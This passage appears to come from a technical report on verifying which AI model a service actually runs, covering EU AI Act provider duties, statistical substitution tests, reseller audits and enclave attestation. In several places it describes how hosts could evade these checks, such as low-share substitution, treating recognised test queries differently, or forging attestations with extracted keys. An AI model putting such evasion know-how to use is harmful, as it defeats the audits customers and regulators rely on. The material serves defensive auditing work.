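Developers publish far more about their tests than about which system the tests apply to. Abraham and Bucknall tried to trace each developer's latest safety document to the model then in service. No document met all three of their conditions for a complete chain: a unique version named in the document, access to that version through the API, and a method clear enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

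Tracking can fail when a developer uses different model names in its safety document and its API, as OpenAI does for GPT-5. The safety document gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The document doesn't connect the two sets of names, so a customer using a fixed snapshot can't tell which results apply to it.

Anthropic came closest, stating in its document for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not all of these results describe the released model.

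The zero in the table's last row depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. If a published link between an API name and an evaluation were enough, Anthropic might deserve the point for Opus 4.7. But Abraham and Bucknall also looked for a way to verify that the deployed weights, system prompt and classifiers match the tested ones. The name in an API response can't establish this, because it is only the company's own statement. Such verification usually needs attestation or an inspection, so a zero for every developer is less surprising than it looks. The lack of a map from aliases to snapshots is easier to fix, since a developer could publish one on a web page.

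Abraham and Bucknall assessed the seven hosts on four additional criteria. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks met two. Only Together disclosed the number format for each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and call the same version later. However, the hash is Replicate's own claim about what its servers run, so it protects customers better against mix-ups than against a dishonest host.

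Outsiders who run their own comparisons may also break a contract. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five have broader clauses against using the service to build competing products, which may or may not cover an independent safety test. Together's terms also prohibit benchmarking, although its service is one of the easier ones to test because it discloses its number formats.

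One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently repeated the scoring. For change logs that describe model behaviour, the text once gives a count of four, while the scores show three. The scorecard also uses only public evidence, so a developer may keep excellent internal records and still score zero. Meta's API was available only to some users for part of the study. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company manages its models best, but there is much stronger evidence that customers can't check the chain for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation, which a later section discusses.

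### When duties move under Article 25

In the EU AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, another company becomes the provider in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
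- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The recruitment firm would become a provider through the last of these, even if it never changed Heron 3's weights. Schnurr (2026) gives almost the same example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, where a company sends job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. He finds the outcome less clear when a company licenses an assistant for all its staff and some of them use it to summarise or compare CVs.

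According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), under draft guidance from the European Commission, a system that only points a person to relevant data may be doing preparatory work and so escape the high-risk category. A system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation would not. On that reading, a plain summary is less likely to be classed as high-risk than a comparison that identifies the best person, but staff can move from one to the other by rewording a question.

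Schnurr also imagines a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants and extends it to promotion decisions and the analysis of video recordings. If the tool's original assessment did not anticipate these changes, the retailer would probably become its provider. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the vendor remains the provider, and the open question is whether the system needs a new assessment.

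Once a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate, which under the July amendments includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. None of this is required if the original provider clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

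Developers have a strong reason to make that statement. Mayer Brown reports that, under the draft guidance, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. A developer can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to cooperate by changing its terms. A recruitment firm that ignored the exclusion would have all of a provider's duties and the least help in meeting them, so it should read the terms before building anything.

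Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and other help that the provider needs. This requirement covers hosts, but the Act doesn't specify how information should reach the provider from a supplier further up the chain. The recruitment firm can negotiate with its host, but Heron 3's developer has the details the firm needs about training and testing.

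Schnurr proposes that information should pass through existing contracts. The firm would ask the host, and the host would ask the developer under a matching, or "back-to-back", agreement. This is more practical than requiring the firm to find and contract with every supplier, but each promise then depends on the one before it. If the developer gives the host five days' notice of a new snapshot, the host can't reliably promise the firm ten days' notice.

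Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. That would protect a small software company from demands by providers it has no contract with, but it could leave a provider with no claim on the party that knows most about the model. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Microsoft, which runs a large cloud service. The paper states that the views are Schnurr's own.

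The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Many systems will never be high-risk. Tern Support 2, the shop assistant from the earlier example, would probably fall outside Article 25, so its owner would have to get the same information by contract.

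### When modifying a general-purpose model creates a new provider

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and it doesn't say when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission compares the computing power used to train the modification with that used for the original:

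$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so if a modifier keeps all the weights and trains them in the same way, the test depends on the relative amounts of data. If the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. A firm that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens would reach one five-thousandth of the threshold.

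The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The test is still a poor measure of whether an old safety result applies. Evaluators sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training a model on a few examples, and a deployer could do the same by accident or on purpose. A host may quantize the weights or remove a safety filter without any training. Compute is only an indication, so a small change that greatly increased systemic risk could in principle still qualify. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as the specific condition, so companies will probably rely on it.

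A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its modification, including the new training data. If the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and mitigate risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

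For the original developer, however, the guidelines count everything it does after starting the main training run, including distillation and quantization, as part of the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the compute threshold applies only to other companies. A developer could therefore replace a snapshot with a heavily retrained one, and the Commission would still treat both as the same model. The developer would have to update its documentation and continue to assess systemic risks where those duties apply, but a certificate that identified the model by its legal name would cover both versions.

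A website that only stores a model for download doesn't become its provider, because the guidelines assign that role to the developer that uploads it. Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may help decide whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. If the recruitment firm fine-tuned Heron 3 on the cloud company's servers, the firm would have chosen the data, but another company would have held the weights.

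### Dividing the duties

The Act gives the recruitment firm some of the records it needs. Providers of general-purpose models must give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on those models, with exemptions for some open-source models. According to the Commission's FAQ, this documentation covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. The list doesn't include a hash of the tested weights or the number format that a particular host uses.

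Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says it is not always clear who must comply after a modification, and it outlines ways to settle this by contract. Contracts also have to settle which company bears the losses when a conversion goes wrong, because Article 25 and the guidelines assign only regulatory duties. The table lists the EU duties and a reasonable division of the remaining responsibilities.

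| | Developer | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU duties | Document the general-purpose model for regulators and companies that build on it; manage systemic risks where they apply; help a new provider of a high-risk system unless its terms excluded that use | Agree in writing on help for providers of high-risk systems; take on a provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies such a system | Take on a provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to high-risk use |
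| Records to pass on | Signed manifest, snapshot name, chat template, recommended settings, test results and known faults | Hash of the served copy, conversion record, number format, filters, software version, and a log of changes and faults | Intended use, prompt version, fine-tuning data, retrieval sources and results for the finished product |
| Errors to answer for | Wrong or faulty files, misleading test results, and faults in any serving software it operates | Bad conversions, wrong settings, misrouted requests and undisclosed substitution | Harmful prompts or training data, unsuitable uses, and failure to test its own changes |
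| Gaps for contracts to fill | Notice of new snapshots and corrected files; permission for customers to benchmark the model | Delivery of the developer's records to the deployer; disclosure of number formats; compensation for serving faults | Notice to suppliers of a high-risk use; reports of faults; access to the hash of weights fine-tuned on the host's servers |

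## Testing a running service from the outside

Suppose the host gives the recruitment firm the hash of its copy of Heron 3. The firm can't tell from the hash whether the servers use that copy, but it can send them prompts and compare the replies with those of a system it trusts. This requires only an account and a reference system, which can be published weights that the firm runs itself, the developer's official API, or the same service at an earlier date. A comparison with an earlier date shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it used the right model to begin with.

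### Names, writing style and test scores

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions 500 times each to four models and their 8-bit copies. The replies gave at most the model family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or number format, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Even the family name is unreliable, as three of the models identified themselves correctly much less often after a system prompt that described them as Meta's LLaMA. A host that replaced a Llama model of 70 billion weights with one of 8 billion would pass this test even without such a prompt, because both identify themselves as Llama.

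A style classifier learns from labelled samples how each model writes. In earlier research cited by Cai and colleagues, classifiers identified the right source about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% of the time for a larger and a smaller model from the same series. Cai and colleagues' own classifiers did no better than chance at telling quantized copies from the originals, even after training on 10,000 replies from each version.

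Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Requiring replies to match word for word, however, is too strict. With randomness in word choice switched off, several hosts' replies to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because different chips and software handle the arithmetic slightly differently.

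### The two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical one. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the reference model and to the service, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

For a single prompt, let $P$ be the distribution of the reference's replies and $Q$ that of the service's. The tester cuts or pads each reply to $L$ tokens. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

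$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, a reply from the reference should agree with a reply from the service as often as two replies from the same source agree with each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

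Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that the reference puts token $v$ at position $i$, and $Q_i(v)$ the same for the service. Two independent replies from the reference both have $v$ there with probability $P_i(v)^2$, and one reply from each source with probability $P_i(v)\,Q_i(v)$. Adding up all positions and tokens gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{v}\big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

For example, if the reference answers "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the service answers each half the time, the result is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. With several prompts, the tester averages the result over them. The true probabilities are unknown, so the tester estimates each term from the average agreement between pairs of sampled replies.

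The formula can also give a distance of zero for two different models. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", also with equal probability. Each word is equally common at each position in both, so the distance is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels that can detect any difference, but these needed far more samples.

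Even two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. A permutation test shows how much:

1. The tester computes the distance $D$ between the two samples.
2. A program pools all the replies, shuffles them and splits them into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. It computes the distance $D^{(b)}$ between the new groups, and repeats the shuffle $B$ times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one:

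$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{D^{(b)} \ge D\}$$

If the two sources are identical, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should not systematically change the distance. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, then $\hat{p} = 0.012$, and a tester working at the 5% significance level would flag the service. The significance level is the chance of flagging a service identical to the reference, and the test's power is the chance of flagging one that differs.

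### What the test catches

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, though power varied widely between models. At the 5% level, the test always caught a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but caught the 8-bit copy only 8% of the time, barely more often than it would flag the original. It caught every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, which it missed about a quarter of the time.

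Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts offer particular models, from nine companies that served Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, which the paper discloses. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

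A test can flag a service without identifying why it differs. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies also seemed less varied, which a lower temperature could explain. A flagged service also isn't necessarily worse, since on programming problems the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

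Cai and colleagues tried the test under harder conditions. It detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often close to 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. They also simulated a host that sends only some requests to an 8-bit copy of a larger model, and the test did about as well as chance when a fifth of the replies came from the copy. A good 8-bit copy is one of the hardest substitutes to detect, so the test would do better against an unrelated model with the same share of traffic. But a host that wants to save money has good reason to choose a substitute that is hard to detect.

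### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These carry much more information than the chosen word. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.81 and one that gives it 0.78 will usually both answer "yes", but a tester who sees the probabilities can tell the models apart. The probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests to the same model, because a server processes requests in changing batches and on different chips, so the tester has to compare averages over repeated requests.

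Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a minimal test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They repeat this request ten times on each occasion, average the values for each token and use a permutation test to decide whether the averages have changed. This detected a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

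Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At 14 endpoints run by Fireworks, they found nine likely changes, a rate of about 2.2 per endpoint per year. These may not all be model substitutions, because the method doesn't distinguish a new model from a new chip or a software update. But a deployer could use a detected change to decide when to run a more expensive test.

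Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts' models, returned token probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' survey of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek provided these probabilities, but Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not. Several providers had already restricted related features after researchers used them to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe another method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, so that at a low temperature a tiny change in the model can change the visible answer. They report results on par with the best probability-based methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

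### Resellers that claim to offer official models

The best-known audit of resellers, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers the shadow APIs mentioned earlier. It identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. It tested three of them in depth, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of chosen questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. On two services, for example, the model offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official API did.

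LLMmap's errors alone probably don't explain these results. In a controlled trial, it missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average. However, the trial had only three honest endpoints, and a reseller's own system prompt could shift a fingerprint further than anything in the trial. Four of the eleven mismatches also pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. In some of these four cases, LLMmap may have confused two closely related models.

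Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest falls in accuracy, even though its fingerprint matched at all three resellers. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy. The more expensive endpoints were not measurably more accurate, though 24 endpoints are too few to settle whether price predicts accuracy.

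Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and its fingerprint matches another, but they don't infer that the operator intended to deceive. They don't extend the results to the 14 services they did not test, or to dates outside the study period, September to December 2025. An operator could have changed the model behind an endpoint the day after it passed.

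### Telling a different model from different settings

A test for exact equality will flag almost any host. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports that an official API passed a comparison with itself while all six third-party routes failed, and limits this finding to the prompts, settings and period tested. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared hosts of the same downloadable model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairings. They attribute the differences to quantization and serving software. A failed test is therefore not enough to show fraud.

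One response is to test behaviour that differs between models but should depend less on ordinary settings. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks, since a system prompt may change a model's wording without changing that choice. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models consistently pick some options more often than others, and 250 such requests are usually enough to detect a complete substitution. But for some models, even minor changes to the settings made the test reject them, and Miao and colleagues warn that their test alone can't distinguish substitution from other changes in how a host serves the model.

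Two methods from 2026 deal more directly with settings such as temperature. In one, IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, the tester asks for random digits or strings, and a classifier rates how typical each reply is of the claimed model. Changing the temperature alters how random the replies are but largely preserves each model's characteristic patterns. In one comparison, IRIS estimated that 4% of replies came from another model when only the temperature had changed, and 53% after an actual model swap.

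API-TAIL, which Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed, relies on a difference in pattern. A new temperature or a penalty on repetition shifts all the replies together, whereas partial substitution leaves most replies unchanged and adds a few odd ones. The tester needs the claimed model's weights and uses them to score each reply:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

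Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, a measure of how improbable it is under the claimed model, $H_t$ is the expected surprisal at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A typical reply scores near zero. To offset most of the effect of unknown settings, the tester finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The limit on that count comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 permitted configurations and taking the strictest threshold that any of them requires. For long replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the test flags a host if more than 5 of 200 replies score above 3.

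| | IRIS | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference needed | Replies from a trusted service | The claimed model's weights |
| Requests per audit | 80 | 200 |
| Share of replies substituted | 30% | 10% |
| Substitutions caught | 85% on average, for the 218 of 272 model pairs that IRIS separates well | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |
| False alarms | 1.7% overall | At most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints |

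The two columns come from different models and substitution rates, so they don't show which method is better. When Mei and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' MMD test on short replies, with the same allowance for permitted settings as API-TAIL, it caught none of the 10% substitutions. Much of its sensitivity had come from detecting changes that API-TAIL is designed to ignore.

Both IRIS and API-TAIL have difficulty distinguishing closely related models. The 54 model pairs that IRIS separates poorly include many from the same family. In long replies from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL almost never detected the previous release of Qwen, even when that release produced a quarter of the replies. A provider that kept some customers on the previous release without telling them could therefore pass the test.

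In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, API-TAIL also flagged a host that adds its own system prompt. The alarm is false if the certificate covers only the weights. Tern Support 2's manifest fixes the system prompt, so an extra one would end its certificate and the alarm would be correct. Hosts of 4-bit copies passed on short replies, although using such a copy would also end Tern's certificate. Before collecting any replies, the tester should therefore use the certificate to decide which changes to permit.

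### How many queries partial substitution takes

Suppose a check flags 10% of genuine replies and 60% of substituted ones. If a share $f$ of the traffic goes to the substitute, the expected share of flagged replies is

$$0.1(1-f) + 0.6f = 0.1 + 0.5f$$

The tester sends $n$ queries and counts the flags. With the genuine model, the flagged share varies around 10% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/n} = 0.3/\sqrt{n}$. For a 5% significance level, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 10%. For 90% power, the share expected under substitution has to be another 1.282 standard deviations above the threshold. Therefore

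$$0.5f = (1.645 + 1.282)\,\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{3.08}{f^2}$$

If a tenth of the traffic is substituted, the tester needs about 310 queries. If a hundredth is, the number rises to about 31,000. (Substitution also makes the count slightly more variable, and allowing for this raises the figures to about 360 and 31,400.)

The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the share of replies substituted. In 310 replies from the genuine model, the tester expects 31 flags, give or take about 5. Substituting a tenth of the replies adds about 15 flags, which is enough to notice, but substituting a hundredth adds only 1.5, too few to distinguish from random variation. Sending ten times as many queries produces ten times as many extra flags, but it also increases the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The tester therefore needs a hundred times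 as many queries to detect a share ten times smaller. Detecting the misrouting that at first affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests would have taken about 48,000 queries, if the check worked equally well on misrouted replies.

A check that almost never flags a genuine reply escapes this rule. Then a single flag is strong evidence, and the tester only has to wait for one. If the check still flags 60% of substituted replies, the number of queries needed for a 90% chance of at least one flag satisfies

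$$(1 - 0.6f)^n = 0.1$$

which gives about 38 queries for a tenth of the traffic and 383 for a hundredth. Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that the number grows only in proportion to $1/f$ in such cases, and many pairs of commercial models came close to this in their experiments.

These savings require extra testing of the genuine service. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5% in 383 queries, the check must flag fewer than about one genuine reply in 7,700. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 23,000 genuine replies without a flag. The tester can reuse these replies in later audits only while the genuine service stays the same.

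Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A customer who tests an honest service every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating a failed test with new replies removes most of the alarms caused by chance. It doesn't remove those caused by a permitted setting that the test fails to allow for, because the setting will affect the new replies too.

### Who should send the queries, and what to compare them with

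At the prices in Miao and colleagues' study, 31,000 short requests would cost between about 40 cents and $6, so cost is rarely the main obstacle for an auditor. But that many similar requests from one account would not look like ordinary use, and a provider may treat queries it recognises as tests differently from the rest of its traffic.

For that reason, an independent auditor should send the queries from ordinary paid accounts and without notice. It should cover the regions and subscription levels that customers use, spread the queries over the day, and regularly replace the prompts with new ones that resemble real requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't contact the shadow services during their study because that could have changed how the endpoints behaved. Deployers should also run some of the tests through their own accounts, because a fault like the Claude misrouting can affect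 only some accounts.

The auditor also needs permission, since many providers' terms restrict or may restrict benchmarking. A provider that wants a certificate could agree in advance to unannounced tests from accounts it doesn't know about. This would be a small burden for an honest provider. A developer can usefully test the companies that host its models, as Moonshot AI does, but someone else should also test the developer's own service.

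If the weights are public, the auditor can run its own reference copy of the model and check that copy's hash against the one on the certificate. If they are secret, most methods use the developer's official API as the reference. With the official API as its reference, *KBF* (2026), a method based on the limits of each model's knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions and rejected none of 16 honest controls. With so few controls, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

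An auditor can use the official API as a reference for checking a reseller, but not for checking the developer. If OpenAI served a different model from the one an evaluator had tested, comparing OpenAI's API with itself would not reveal the difference. The auditor needs a reference that the developer can't change after the evaluation.

The easiest reference to obtain is a record of the model's replies made during the evaluation. While Heron 3's evaluator has the final checkpoint in February, it could send several thousand short prompts through the interface and settings planned for release, and keep the prompts and replies secret. After release, it would send the same prompts from ordinary accounts and compare the two sets of replies with a two-sample test. Each prompt becomes less useful once the provider has seen it often enough to recognise it, so the evaluator should record far more prompts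 than one test needs and use them gradually. The record is reliable only if the developer supplied the right checkpoint, which is another reason to ask for a signed manifest at handover.

Alternatively, a trusted body could keep a copy of the weights, or have guaranteed access to one on the developer's premises. It could then generate new reference replies whenever it needed them and use tests such as API-TAIL. The developer would face a greater risk of theft, and the body would need enough computing power to run the model.

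*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third arrangement, in which the auditor marks the model before release. Many services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes these summaries slightly more likely to use certain words, which are determined by a secret key. The auditor can later use the key to check any published summary without access to the servers. In tests on several model families, the check reliably caught a switch to another family or size, though heavy rewriting of the summaries weakened the signal.

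The arrangement requires the provider's cooperation, and it verifies only the summary. The certified model could write the summary while another model writes the answer. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence from inside the host's servers, such as hardware attestation.

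## Proving from the inside which model is running

A host can supply evidence from inside its servers in three ways. Its hardware can report what it has loaded, someone else can repeat a sample of the host's calculations, or the host can attach a mathematical proof to its answers. All three need the host's cooperation, and they differ in cost and in whom a customer has to trust.

### How hardware attestation works

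A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It isolates the programs it runs and encrypts their memory, so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change them. It can also attest to what it has loaded. The recruitment firm could use attestation to check its host's copy of Heron 3 as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
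2. The processor signs the measurement with a private key that only the chip holds. It includes a random number that the firm has just sent, so the host can't reuse an old report.
3. The firm's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the published hash of the approved software.
4. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the signed report. The firm encrypts its requests with that key, so only that enclave can read them.

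With a measurement $M$, a random number $N$, the enclave's public key $pk$ and the chip's private key $sk$, the attestation is

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M, N, pk)$$

Without the fourth step, the host could show the firm a report from one honest machine and send its requests to another.

A server usually loads the weights after the enclave has started, so the hardware's initial measurement does not cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells AI services running in enclaves, therefore includes in the measurement the expected hash of the weights and the code that checks the weights against it. If either is missing from the measurement, a machine can give a valid attestation and then load a different model.

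Cohere offers attestation to customers of its Model Vault Encrypted service. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a program on the customer's side checks every session and sends nothing if a check fails. On AMD processors, the program compares the hardware's report with AMD's certificates. On Intel processors, it relies on a token that Intel's verification service issues and that expires after a few minutes. NVIDIA's service checks the graphics processor (GPU) in both cases. Customers can also view the results in a web app, but Cohere warns that this display doesn't prove which machine handled a particular request.

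The guide lists firmware, the operating system, the approved programs and the inference software among the measured parts, but not a separate hash of the model's weights. A customer who wants to match the service to an evaluation should therefore ask whether Cohere's approved values are tied to specific weights, and what the hash of those weights is.

### Joining the evaluation to the service

Attestation shows what is running but not how it performed in a test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that links the two. They set six goals:

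- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: the attestation ties each result to an approved version of the test.
- Confidentiality: the developer's weights and the auditor's questions stay secret.
- Transparency: hashes of the software, model and test are public, and anyone can rebuild the software to check it.
- Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
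- Output verifiability: users can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The process starts with an optional preparation step, in which an enclave quantizes the model and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of the original and the copy. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes only the overall result $R$, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test. When the service starts, another enclave fetches these statements from a public log, loads the model and stops if the hash doesn't match. It then signs every answer along with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. For a model $m$ and a hash function $H$, the two signed statements are

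$$\big(H(m), H(\text{test})\big) \to R, \qquad \big(H(m), \text{prompt}\big) \to (\text{answer}, R)$$

The same $H(m)$ appears in both, so a user can trace an answer back to the test. Schnabl and colleagues would also let a provider audit the quantized copy and serve the original, treating the copy as an approximation. That breaks the most useful link, the one between the answer and the test, because the preparation statement, like any conversion record, doesn't show that the two models behave alike.

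Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The copy answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on a GPU. They attribute the gap to the lower precision and a shorter context.

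| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At the enclave's speed, a 200-token reply takes almost two minutes. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because the language model ran without a GPU. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. (The paper gives 21.7 as the ratio of enclave to GPU costs, but in its price table that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.) Schnabl and colleagues estimate that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. They did not build one, and they note that the GPU enclaves available to them could not spread a model over several GPUs.

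### When the host owns the machine

Schnabl and colleagues want their system to resist attackers with physical access, and they rely on encrypted memory for this. In 2025, several groups of researchers got around this protection by attaching fairly cheap equipment to a server's memory, and in some cases they extracted keys that sign attestations. Chip makers largely replied that they had not designed the affected products to withstand such physical attacks.

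That reply may satisfy a company that rents enclaves from a cloud provider it trusts and worries mainly about remote hackers. It is much less reassuring to an auditor checking the host itself, since the host owns the machines and can open them in private. A host that extracted a key could sign an attestation for Heron 3 on a computer running a smaller model. Attestation is therefore strong evidence against mistakes and remote intrusion, but weaker evidence against deception by a determined host.

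The evidence is stronger if someone other than the developer controls the building. A developer that rents enclaves from a cloud company can't open the servers, so customers who trust the cloud company can use attestation to check the developer. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the enclave technology and runs the servers, so users have to trust it in both roles. An auditor could also seal the servers and inspect the seals without warning.

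Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the steps on different makers' hardware, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. Users could also require all the attestations to agree, so that a forger would have to defeat every one. But each enclave would hold the weights and test questions, so an attacker could steal them by breaking just one.

### Re-running a sample of requests

An auditor with access to the certified weights can check a host by repeating some of its work. The host first logs each request with the reply, the settings and the random seed used to generate it, and publishes a hash of the log. The auditor then picks requests at random and runs them again on trusted hardware.

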